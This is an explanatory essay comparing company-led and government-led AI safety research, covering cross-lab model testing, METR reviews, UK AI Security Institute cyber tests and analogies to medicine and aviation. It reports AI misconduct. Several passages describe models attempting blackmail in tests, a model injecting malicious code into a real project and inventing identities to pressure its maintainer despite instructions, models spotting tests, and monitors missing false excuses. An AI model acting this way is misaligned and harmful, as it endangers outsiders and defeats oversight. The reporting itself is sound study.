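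The four founders and several philanthropic donors committed more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. The fund began making grants in April 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum announced a new group of recipients in December 2025. The original commitment roughly equals the NIST center's budget for fiscal 2026 alone, so it could not support much research at a time. Some of the money comes from the companies whose models the researchers study, so a researcher who hopes for a second grant may hesitate to embarrass a donor. Having several donors makes it harder for any one company to punish an unwelcome result.

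In March 2025 all the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about the dangers of frontier models. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. This probably took so long partly because competitors who exchange information about unreleased products have to worry about antitrust law.

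The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives jailbreaks and poisoned training data as examples of vulnerabilities. If Google's staff find a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models, they can warn Anthropic and OpenAI before an attacker finds it. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum emphasized chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced hacking.

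Voluntary information sharing by companies is useful for problems that they all want to fix, but less suited to problems that would embarrass the company reporting them. A company can keep quiet about a failure that its competitors don't know about, and outsiders cannot easily tell how often that happens.

The Frontier Model Forum also publishes guidance, including a series of technical reports, begun in April 2025, on safety frameworks. In these frameworks, a company states which capabilities would lead it to add protections or delay a release. The Forum has since drafted a framework on jailbreaks and is taking public comments until December 21, 2026, which it will review in consultation with its members. The process resembles a NIST request for comment, except that the companies the guidance is for help decide which suggestions to accept.

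### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and they published their findings on August 27. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran its own tests through the other's developer API. Each also relaxed some external filters on its own models that would have interrupted the tests.

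OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions meant to provoke false statements. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often and made more errors. Which behavior is safer depends on the use. A lawyer checking a citation would probably prefer a refusal to an invented case, but a student with a simple question might find a model that refuses most of the time useless.

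Anthropic was mainly interested in alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. It judged o3 at least as well aligned as its own models in most of its tests. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often cooperated with simulated users who wanted help making drugs or biological weapons, or planning a terrorist attack. Every model it studied, including its own, sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator when given a strong reason and an opportunity.

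Both companies published results that made a competitor look better than themselves in some respect, which counts in the exercise's favor. Competitors are also well qualified to inspect each other's models, because their researchers know how models fail and have little commercial reason to overlook a flaw.

Anthropic and OpenAI had a reason to be polite when they tested each other's models. Each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, so a harsh report could invite a harsh reply. The companies also ran different tests, so readers can't combine the results into a ranking. Anthropic cautioned that it knew its own models much better than OpenAI's and was not attempting an exact comparison. All the tested models were on sale before the findings came out, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 about three weeks earlier, so customers were already moving to a model that Anthropic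 had not tested.

Access could also be withdrawn. At the start of August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, but this left Anthropic to decide what counted as one.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company can also invite a reviewer that doesn't sell models. The nonprofit METR has done several such reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in those months that assessed the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

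METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, a METR review (2026) found that one section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic proposed changes, and METR updated its review to account for them. The exchange shows that an outside reviewer with no power over a company can still get it to improve its argument.

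#### What Anthropic argued and what METR concluded

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, one section concerned misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic built its case from eight claims. The main steps were roughly these:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about would do little expected harm.
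3. A severe problem that affects a model's behavior everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent it in most of the cases considered.

On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

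METR therefore accepted the conclusion but trusted only the part of the argument that relies on the model's limited ability to act covertly. That part will weaken soonest, because it is reassuring only until Anthropic trains a more capable model, and the company releases new models every few months.

The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report could not have discovered this, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders see the private version.

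#### The terms of access

METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's feedback. The veto could still have made the reviewers more cautious as they wrote, though their criticism was not gentle.

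METR got more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

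More access gave METR a better basis for its judgment but left readers less able to check that judgment. Readers have to trust METR somewhat as they would trust a financial auditor, but METR is not bound by the laws and professional rules that govern auditors.

METR used its independence in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's own warning thresholds.

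All of these reviews came late. The August report covered models as of mid-July, and METR's first verdict on it appeared in late October, after Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1. A review on that schedule can improve the next risk report, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release the models it covers.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The NIST center used the same abbreviation until June 2025. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and does its own research. It says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

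In 2025 the institute reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. Its funding was nearly $90 million at recent exchange rates, about nine times the maximum Congress provided for the NIST center in fiscal 2026. SIIA's complaint about a tenfold gap was therefore roughly right about funding.

The institute has no more legal power over developers than the NIST center does, so it had to accept Anthropic's refusal to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It can offer companies skilled testers and a connection to the UK's security agencies.

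Companies that cooperate with the institute give it deep access. They let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. In a recent study, its researchers could also read the full reasoning of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This reasoning is the text a model produces while working toward an answer, and it can show whether the model considered the harm it might do, which the final answer often doesn't.

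The institute also funds outside researchers. Its largest such program, the Alignment Project, started in July 2025 with £15 million for work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Anthropic and Amazon were among the original backers, and OpenAI later added money. Because companies partly fund this government-led program, it has a milder version of the Frontier Model Forum's conflict of interest.

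The institute publishes a good deal, though not everything. For example, it withheld its biology results for OpenAI's o1 but has since published detailed reports on named American models.

### The December 2026 test

On December 1, 2026, the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers use to measure hacking ability. Zero Energy imitated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

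Testers usually plant a weakness in a range so that there is at least one way in, but they planted none in the Zero Energy range. A model received a single goal, to gain administrative control of the most sensitive part of the network, and had to find a way there without human help.

| Model | Completed runs it solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
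| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The newer Astra took just over a third as long as the older one and cost about 40 percent as much.

If the runs were independent, twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. That would still be a very high rate for an attacker who can try again. In April, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the institute's range imitating a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

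#### Conditions that made the task easier

The institute ran the test without the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other limits. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it. It was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services that most organizations now depend on. The institute had also turned off one built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation.

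An error in the network's setup also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. It is hard to know how much this helped them, but it would matter most if the outer systems were the hardest to break into.

Zorz also reports that the institute thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could have improved the results.

The test shows less about how much further the models could go. The institute ran out of time when it tested o1 in 2024, whereas this time the test was not hard enough. Both Astra models solved every completed run, so Zero Energy can now distinguish them only by time and cost. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

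#### What happened with the results

The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about a week before OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI was therefore still giving British testers early access, despite the reported US request to test new models first. At launch, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability. The institute's results support that rating, but OpenAI decided both the rating and the release.

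The NCSC told British organizations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack, and it did not need OpenAI's agreement to do so. This is probably the clearest advantage of putting a test program inside a government, because a national security agency can turn a test result into advice for hospitals and banks that would never read a technical report. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other companies' frontier models. Until it does, the results can't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than its competitors' models.

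### The July 2026 incident

Four months earlier, on July 28, 2026, the institute's security team noticed data leaving one of its own test systems in an unusual way. A model had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can inspect and reuse. It had also invented online identities to pressure the volunteer maintaining the project into accepting the code. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

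According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its researchers gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs total. They deliberately gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, a model took actions against real people or organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
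| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero result for the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten would have a nearly 40 percent chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

A human reviewer refused the malicious code, and the institute found no resulting harm. But it acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, where people happened to be careful but no technical barrier would reliably have stopped the model.

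#### Why it happened

The challenge was hard, and a mistake in the instructions sometimes made it look impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake only partly explains the misbehavior, since the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because the institute had assumed that well-trained models would not need that instruction. The institute also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security system caught the problem after the model had been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

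Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but also thought it needed purpose-built monitoring.

The institute and Anthropic then jointly investigated the model's behavior. A few researchers on each side could read the complete records, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Each side published its own analysis on October 23. Anthropic described its model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

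In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident in a simulation, so that the model could not harm anyone. Mythos 5 had often described its real targets as part of the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, the researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. This information indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

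As the researchers added information, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking at the same rate. It still attacked in 3 of 25 trials after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to. Several other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked in situations where they described the attack as harmful when asked directly.

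An honest mistake therefore doesn't explain the behavior well. Järviniemi and colleagues favor "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. This is also relevant to METR's doubts about monitoring, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may miss bad behavior when that reasoning contains a false excuse. Anthropic had concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed similar behavior in an earlier incident of its own.

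#### The risk in testing

Companies have had similar accidents. Besides the Hugging Face attack, models from Anthropic and Meta reached other companies' systems after testers accidentally left the models connected to the internet. So the danger comes from testing capable agents without enough containment, whoever runs the test. A public institute faces an additional difficulty because the maintainer, a member of the public, had never agreed to take part in a government experiment.

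The UK institute published its first report on August 4, a week after discovering the problem. The institute promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

Those changes are sensible, but sealed tests are less realistic, and models increasingly detect the difference. In the reconstruction, GPT-6 Astra identified the simulation so often that the researchers left it out of their main comparison. If a model behaves well only because the situation looks like a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real work. Testers will probably have to keep accepting either some risk to outsiders or some doubt about their findings.

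### The two approaches compared

| | Company-led research | The UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly company money, with some philanthropic support for the Forum's research fund | Mostly public money, with company contributions to one grant program |
| Access | Complete for a company's own models; outsiders see what the company allows | Often deep and before release, but only with the developer's consent |
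| Choice of questions | The company, or reviewers responding to the company's own claims | The institute's staff, within the government's priorities |
| Publication | The company decides; Anthropic could veto METR's October review and removed evidence from a later one | The institute decides, but keeps some security findings private and protects companies' information |
| Power to act on results | A company can change, delay or withdraw its model; the Forum and METR can only advise | Cannot stop a release, but can advise developers and, through the NCSC, warn the public |

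Because the institute can choose its own questions, it can give the same test to models from several companies, a practical benefit that the table doesn't capture. OpenAI and Anthropic could not produce a common ranking in 2025, whereas the institute's follow-up to the July incident tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. METR did something comparable in its pilot with four companies, but it needed all four to volunteer.

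The two approaches also overlap. The institute ran its simulations with its own version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic had made freely available, and it needed Anthropic's help to study a failure in its own test. Companies and the government have both used METR as an outside reviewer. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and the institute is sharing its records with METR for a review of the July incident. That is a lot of responsibility for one nonprofit. If METR lost its funding, or companies stopped inviting it to review their work, both company-led and government-led research would lose one of their few experienced outside reviewers.

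## Arguments over who should lead AI safety research

AI companies control the models, employ many of the people who understand them, and can act on a finding within days. Governments can claim independence from developers, classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and a reason to fund research that benefits everyone. AI's record is too short to show how much each advantage matters, but medicine and aviation have longer records. Researchers have also begun to study how well AI companies keep their promises and how they influence policy.

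### What each side brings

The companies' best argument for leading safety research is their access to models, but who has access depends on law as well as technology. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers get data from large online platforms if they show that their request is necessary and proportionate. A platform that objects can propose an alternative. Congress could create a similar right of access to AI models.

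Developers also lack some of the evidence. They know how they built a model, but the organizations that use it know more about what happens afterward, and often nobody collects that information. Governments can be worse informed, even about software they buy. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, depended on a contractor for data from its own software and failed to give state auditors complete and timely records.

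Skilled staff are harder to obtain by law. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors, and the two groups often share ideas about which risks matter. Hiring the same people into a public office might not change what they look for.

Speed matters most once someone has found a problem. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, which is a good reason to tell companies about results early but a weak reason to let them choose what to study. Because agencies hold classified knowledge, government has to take part in the research, but it doesn't necessarily have to lead, since agencies can share some of that knowledge with company staff who have security clearances.

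### Research that no single firm will fund

Some safety research is what economists call a public good. Once a researcher publishes a better way to detect deception in models, every developer can use it, including those that didn't help fund the research.

Suppose a study costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five firms. The total benefit is 20, twice the cost, but a firm that pays alone loses 6. The outcome changes if several firms share the cost equally and publish the results:

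| Firms that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to a firm that pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | – |

A club of all five firms could fund the study for 2 each, but each firm would rather let the other four pay, because it would then gain 4 instead of 2. The firms could agree that nobody pays unless everyone does, but if one refused, the other four would still be tempted to go ahead without it. The club could also keep the results for members. That would make joining worthwhile, because a firm outside the club would gain nothing, but a careless developer that stayed out would not learn how to make its models safer.

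The Frontier Model Forum is the closest existing example of such a club. Its members might agree to fund work in what *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls "areas of mutual interest", where even competitors gain by sharing. These areas include some risk evaluations, risk-management standards and thresholds for unacceptable risk. The paper, a research agenda that more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed in April 2025, compares this work to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety.

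A club of firms would neglect research that mostly benefits outsiders. If another study also cost 10 but was worth 1 to each firm and 30 to the public, the firms would decline to fund it because they would gain only 5 in total. They might even prefer that nobody do a study likely to show that a popular product harms some of its users.

Studies of how AI affects people are a plausible example. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The researchers generally valued such studies but lacked the time, money and participants to do them. About 71 percent of those surveyed worked in universities, so the results don't show that companies had refused to pay. But some of the harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, fall mainly on users.

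Kalkar and colleagues make a related complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress. The bill would have the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and most everyday harms fall well below that level.

Government can fund research that an industry group neglects, but an administration can also leave out subjects it dislikes, just as a company can. The NIST center's small budget does not suggest that Congress has been eager to fund the neglected work.

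### Sponsorship bias in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when companies study their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* systematically reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion, although the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality.

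The usual signs of a badly run study did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who received the treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their results less often. For AI, this suggests that reviewers should check why a company chose a test and whether the results support its summary, as well as whether it ran the test properly.

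The comparison with AI is imperfect. Drug companies may sponsor more trials of products that were already likely to work, which would explain part of the gap. They also clearly want their drugs to succeed, whereas a high score on a hacking test can help sell an AI model but also alarm its customers. The medical evidence therefore applies best to claims that a developer clearly wants to be true, such as that its safeguards work. Findings about harm would be the closest match to AI safety, but the reviewers had only four papers on harm, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

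A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found that results favored the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 percent) and in 85 of 106 that also had other funders (80 percent). Other funders may reduce the bias, or they may choose harder questions. Either way, 80 percent is high enough that adding some public money to a company's project should not be very reassuring. Successful trials probably attract more citations, which would raise both figures.

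### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

The best test of company leadership within AI is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of the commitments that companies began making in July 2023. Sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed about 76 percent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

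Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. Companies did especially badly on the commitment to protect model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores it reports.

These numbers measure what companies disclosed, and the companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security would score zero if it said nothing about it, and a company could get full marks for publishing a good policy that it ignored. The scoring was also sometimes generous, giving companies that made no audio or images full credit for labeling AI-generated audio and images. Some of the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights mostly used other developers' models.

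The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have encouraged better practice, but the members are also large developers with more staff to write reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their testing agreements. Google and Microsoft would presumably receive that credit now.

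The study therefore shows that, 17 months after the first companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. It can't show that companies broke their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and a public report, perhaps after six months, on what each company has done. This would cost little and require no access to models.

### Regulatory capture

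Regulatory capture is the main reason to doubt that government leadership would be independent. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers rules that are too weak. Under their definition, a policy results from capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about, so persuading officials to adopt a good policy does not count.

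In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which kinds of industry influence mattered most:

| Kind of influence | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting AI policy as a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and lobbying through trade associations | 13 |
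| Influence on academics through money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Controlling what officials know, mostly by withholding information | 9 |

Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to hurt competitors. Most did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured.

This evidence is directly about AI, not an analogy from another field, but it records opinions from early 2024. The interviewer also showed people a list of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers. The finding on academics is the most relevant to who should lead research. A university scientist who needs a company's computers has a reason to study what interests the company, even if nobody interferes with the results. Publicly funded computing would reduce that incentive, whoever leads the research.

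*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is particularly prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise turn to the companies that have it. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go further and describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

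*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. Universities, for instance, cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did in comments of the same length. However, private meetings leave no such record, and officials may give more weight to a company's experience than to a long list of citations.

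Other groups besides AI companies also have a motive to influence a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, universities and health care providers. These groups could press a central regulator to hold back useful products. For safety research, the risk of capture by AI companies is probably greater, since they control access to the models. But that risk is a poor argument for putting those companies in charge, because research that a company leads serves its interests even without capture.

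### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. In 1997 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, with one chair from each side. Its members included airlines, manufacturers, and unions for pilots and air traffic controllers, and each sent senior people who could commit their organization to act.

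Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the method in AeroSafety World (2007):

1. The team compiled a record of accidents from 1987 to 1996 as a baseline.
2. For each major type of accident, analysts reconstructed what had happened and listed ways to prevent it. For crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, they studied ten investigation reports and found 106 possible measures.
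3. Another group dropped the weakest measures and those that would be too expensive, slow or unpopular.
4. A permanent data group estimated how much of the risk in the accident record each remaining project would remove.

Participation was voluntary, and members could not share sensitive data without the owner's consent. By late 2007 the data group estimated that the projects had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73 percent. It put the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the eventual savings at more than $670 million a year.

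These estimates come from the team's own model, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the program. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports that the fatality risk fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, but attributes part of the drop to new aircraft and regulations. The program very likely helped, though its exact share is unknown. It has since become part of a broader US Aviation Safety Team, according to *CAST Safety Enhancements*.

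Supporters of voluntary cooperation in AI can learn from this success, but airlines cooperated under a regulator, the FAA, with powers that NIST lacks. FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks the team identified, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't. The FAA can also take away an airline's right to operate.

AI also lacks an agreed record of accidents from which to measure progress. Lessons from a plane crash remain useful because aircraft stay in service for decades, but a new AI model may fail differently from the one it replaces. The aviation team also excluded security-related events from its data, so its results provide no evidence about deliberate attackers, who change their methods when defenders improve.

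The easiest part to copy would be a shared record of incidents, scored by severity, with some protection for companies that report their own mistakes. The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and the UK institute could be early entries. Such a record can also show when a safeguard isn't working. Airlines' voluntary reports showed that pilots were getting used to false alarms from ground-warning systems, and the aviation team then found ways to reduce the false alarms.

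### When government leads badly

The clearest weakness of government leadership in the United States is that a new administration can reverse its predecessor's policies. Wang and colleagues note that President Trump did not undo the companies' 2023 commitments when he revoked Executive Order 14110. The commitments outlasted the order partly because they required so little. Reversals are especially bad for research that needs the same measurements year after year. Companies can also change course, without waiting for an election.

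Pay is another problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that ordinary government offices, unlike the independent laboratory it proposes, cannot compete with industry for the same recruits. The UK institute has still built a large technical staff, so a government that spends enough can overcome much of this disadvantage.

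Both the government and AI companies keep some information secret, as the White House's testing framework and Anthropic's removals from METR's report show. The public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, although the process can be slow. It has no equivalent right to a company's files.

Normal government procurement can also be slow, which matters when a test may be out of date within a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2026) urges agencies to make more use of prizes, agency-linked foundations and "Other Transaction Authority", which lets them sign agreements outside most procurement rules. This recommendation doesn't show how much procurement delays AI research. Faster contracts would leave less time to notice a supplier's conflict of interest, such as Scale AI's ties to the developers it tests.

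### Mixed institutions

Several proposals try to combine public authority with outside expertise. They differ mainly in who pays the researchers and who can overrule them.

#### Federally funded research centers

A federally funded research and development center depends on government money, but a contractor runs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes better recruitment and independent advice as presumed benefits of the centers' long relationships with agencies.

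The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes an outside check on the testing system under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA director helps set the secret standard and then decides which models meet it. The Defense Department would name qualified research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors, but federal agencies would keep the final decision. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

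The centers already have secure facilities and staff who know the subject, and limits on outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. They would be less independent of the government than of developers. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already gives them much of their work. A center might hesitate to tell the department that its benchmark was poor. Letting Congress or a civilian agency choose the assessors would reduce that problem.

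Publishing the criteria for trusted partners is easier to support than the other half of the proposal, because a bank the government did not choose could at least see which requirement it had not met.

#### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private regulators, which would sell their services to AI companies. Officials could then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. The paper acknowledges the danger that a private regulator might help its clients cheat to keep their business.

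States have begun to adopt versions of the idea, according to Kalkar and colleagues. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organizations apply for official status as verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department.

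In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies and give them access similar to an employee's. This could solve the access problem, but there are already disputes over what the evaluators may publish.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest several protections. Evaluators would record their plan before testing, and a neutral authority would settle disputes over access. If a company withheld necessary information, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company would gain nothing by withholding the information. Every evaluation would also produce a public statement of its scope, result and limits.

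Given the evidence from medicine, who pays the verifier matters at least as much. If developers can choose and pay their own verifiers, lenient verifiers will probably attract more clients. A common fund that collected the money and assigned the work would weaken the incentive to be lenient. The researchers who propose these protections work for evaluation organizations, which would gain from a larger market, but the protections would also make it harder for careless evaluators to exploit that market.

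#### Public–private security programs

The case for joint government and industry funding is strong for work that protects AI systems from foreign spies. If a hostile government steals a model, the damage to the country may be much greater than the loss to the company, so the company has too little reason to pay for the best protection.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Participants ranked public–private partnerships sixth in importance among security priorities, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage (first) and sharing information about threats and incidents (second). The proposed partnerships would pay for measures that a single company could not justify commercially.

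Some of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits and could profit from the recommendations. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers at the research organization RAND looked specifically for signs of bias. The ranking is still the judgment of a small group and doesn't show that such partnerships work. Public money would at least give the government something to bargain with. The government could help secure a company's data center and ask for the right to inspect the site in return.

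In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much larger partnership, in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together at highly secure facilities. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than projects led by large technology companies or single countries. Governments would also gain direct access to the models, but they would need outside evaluators because, like companies, they would have money and prestige invested in a model's success.
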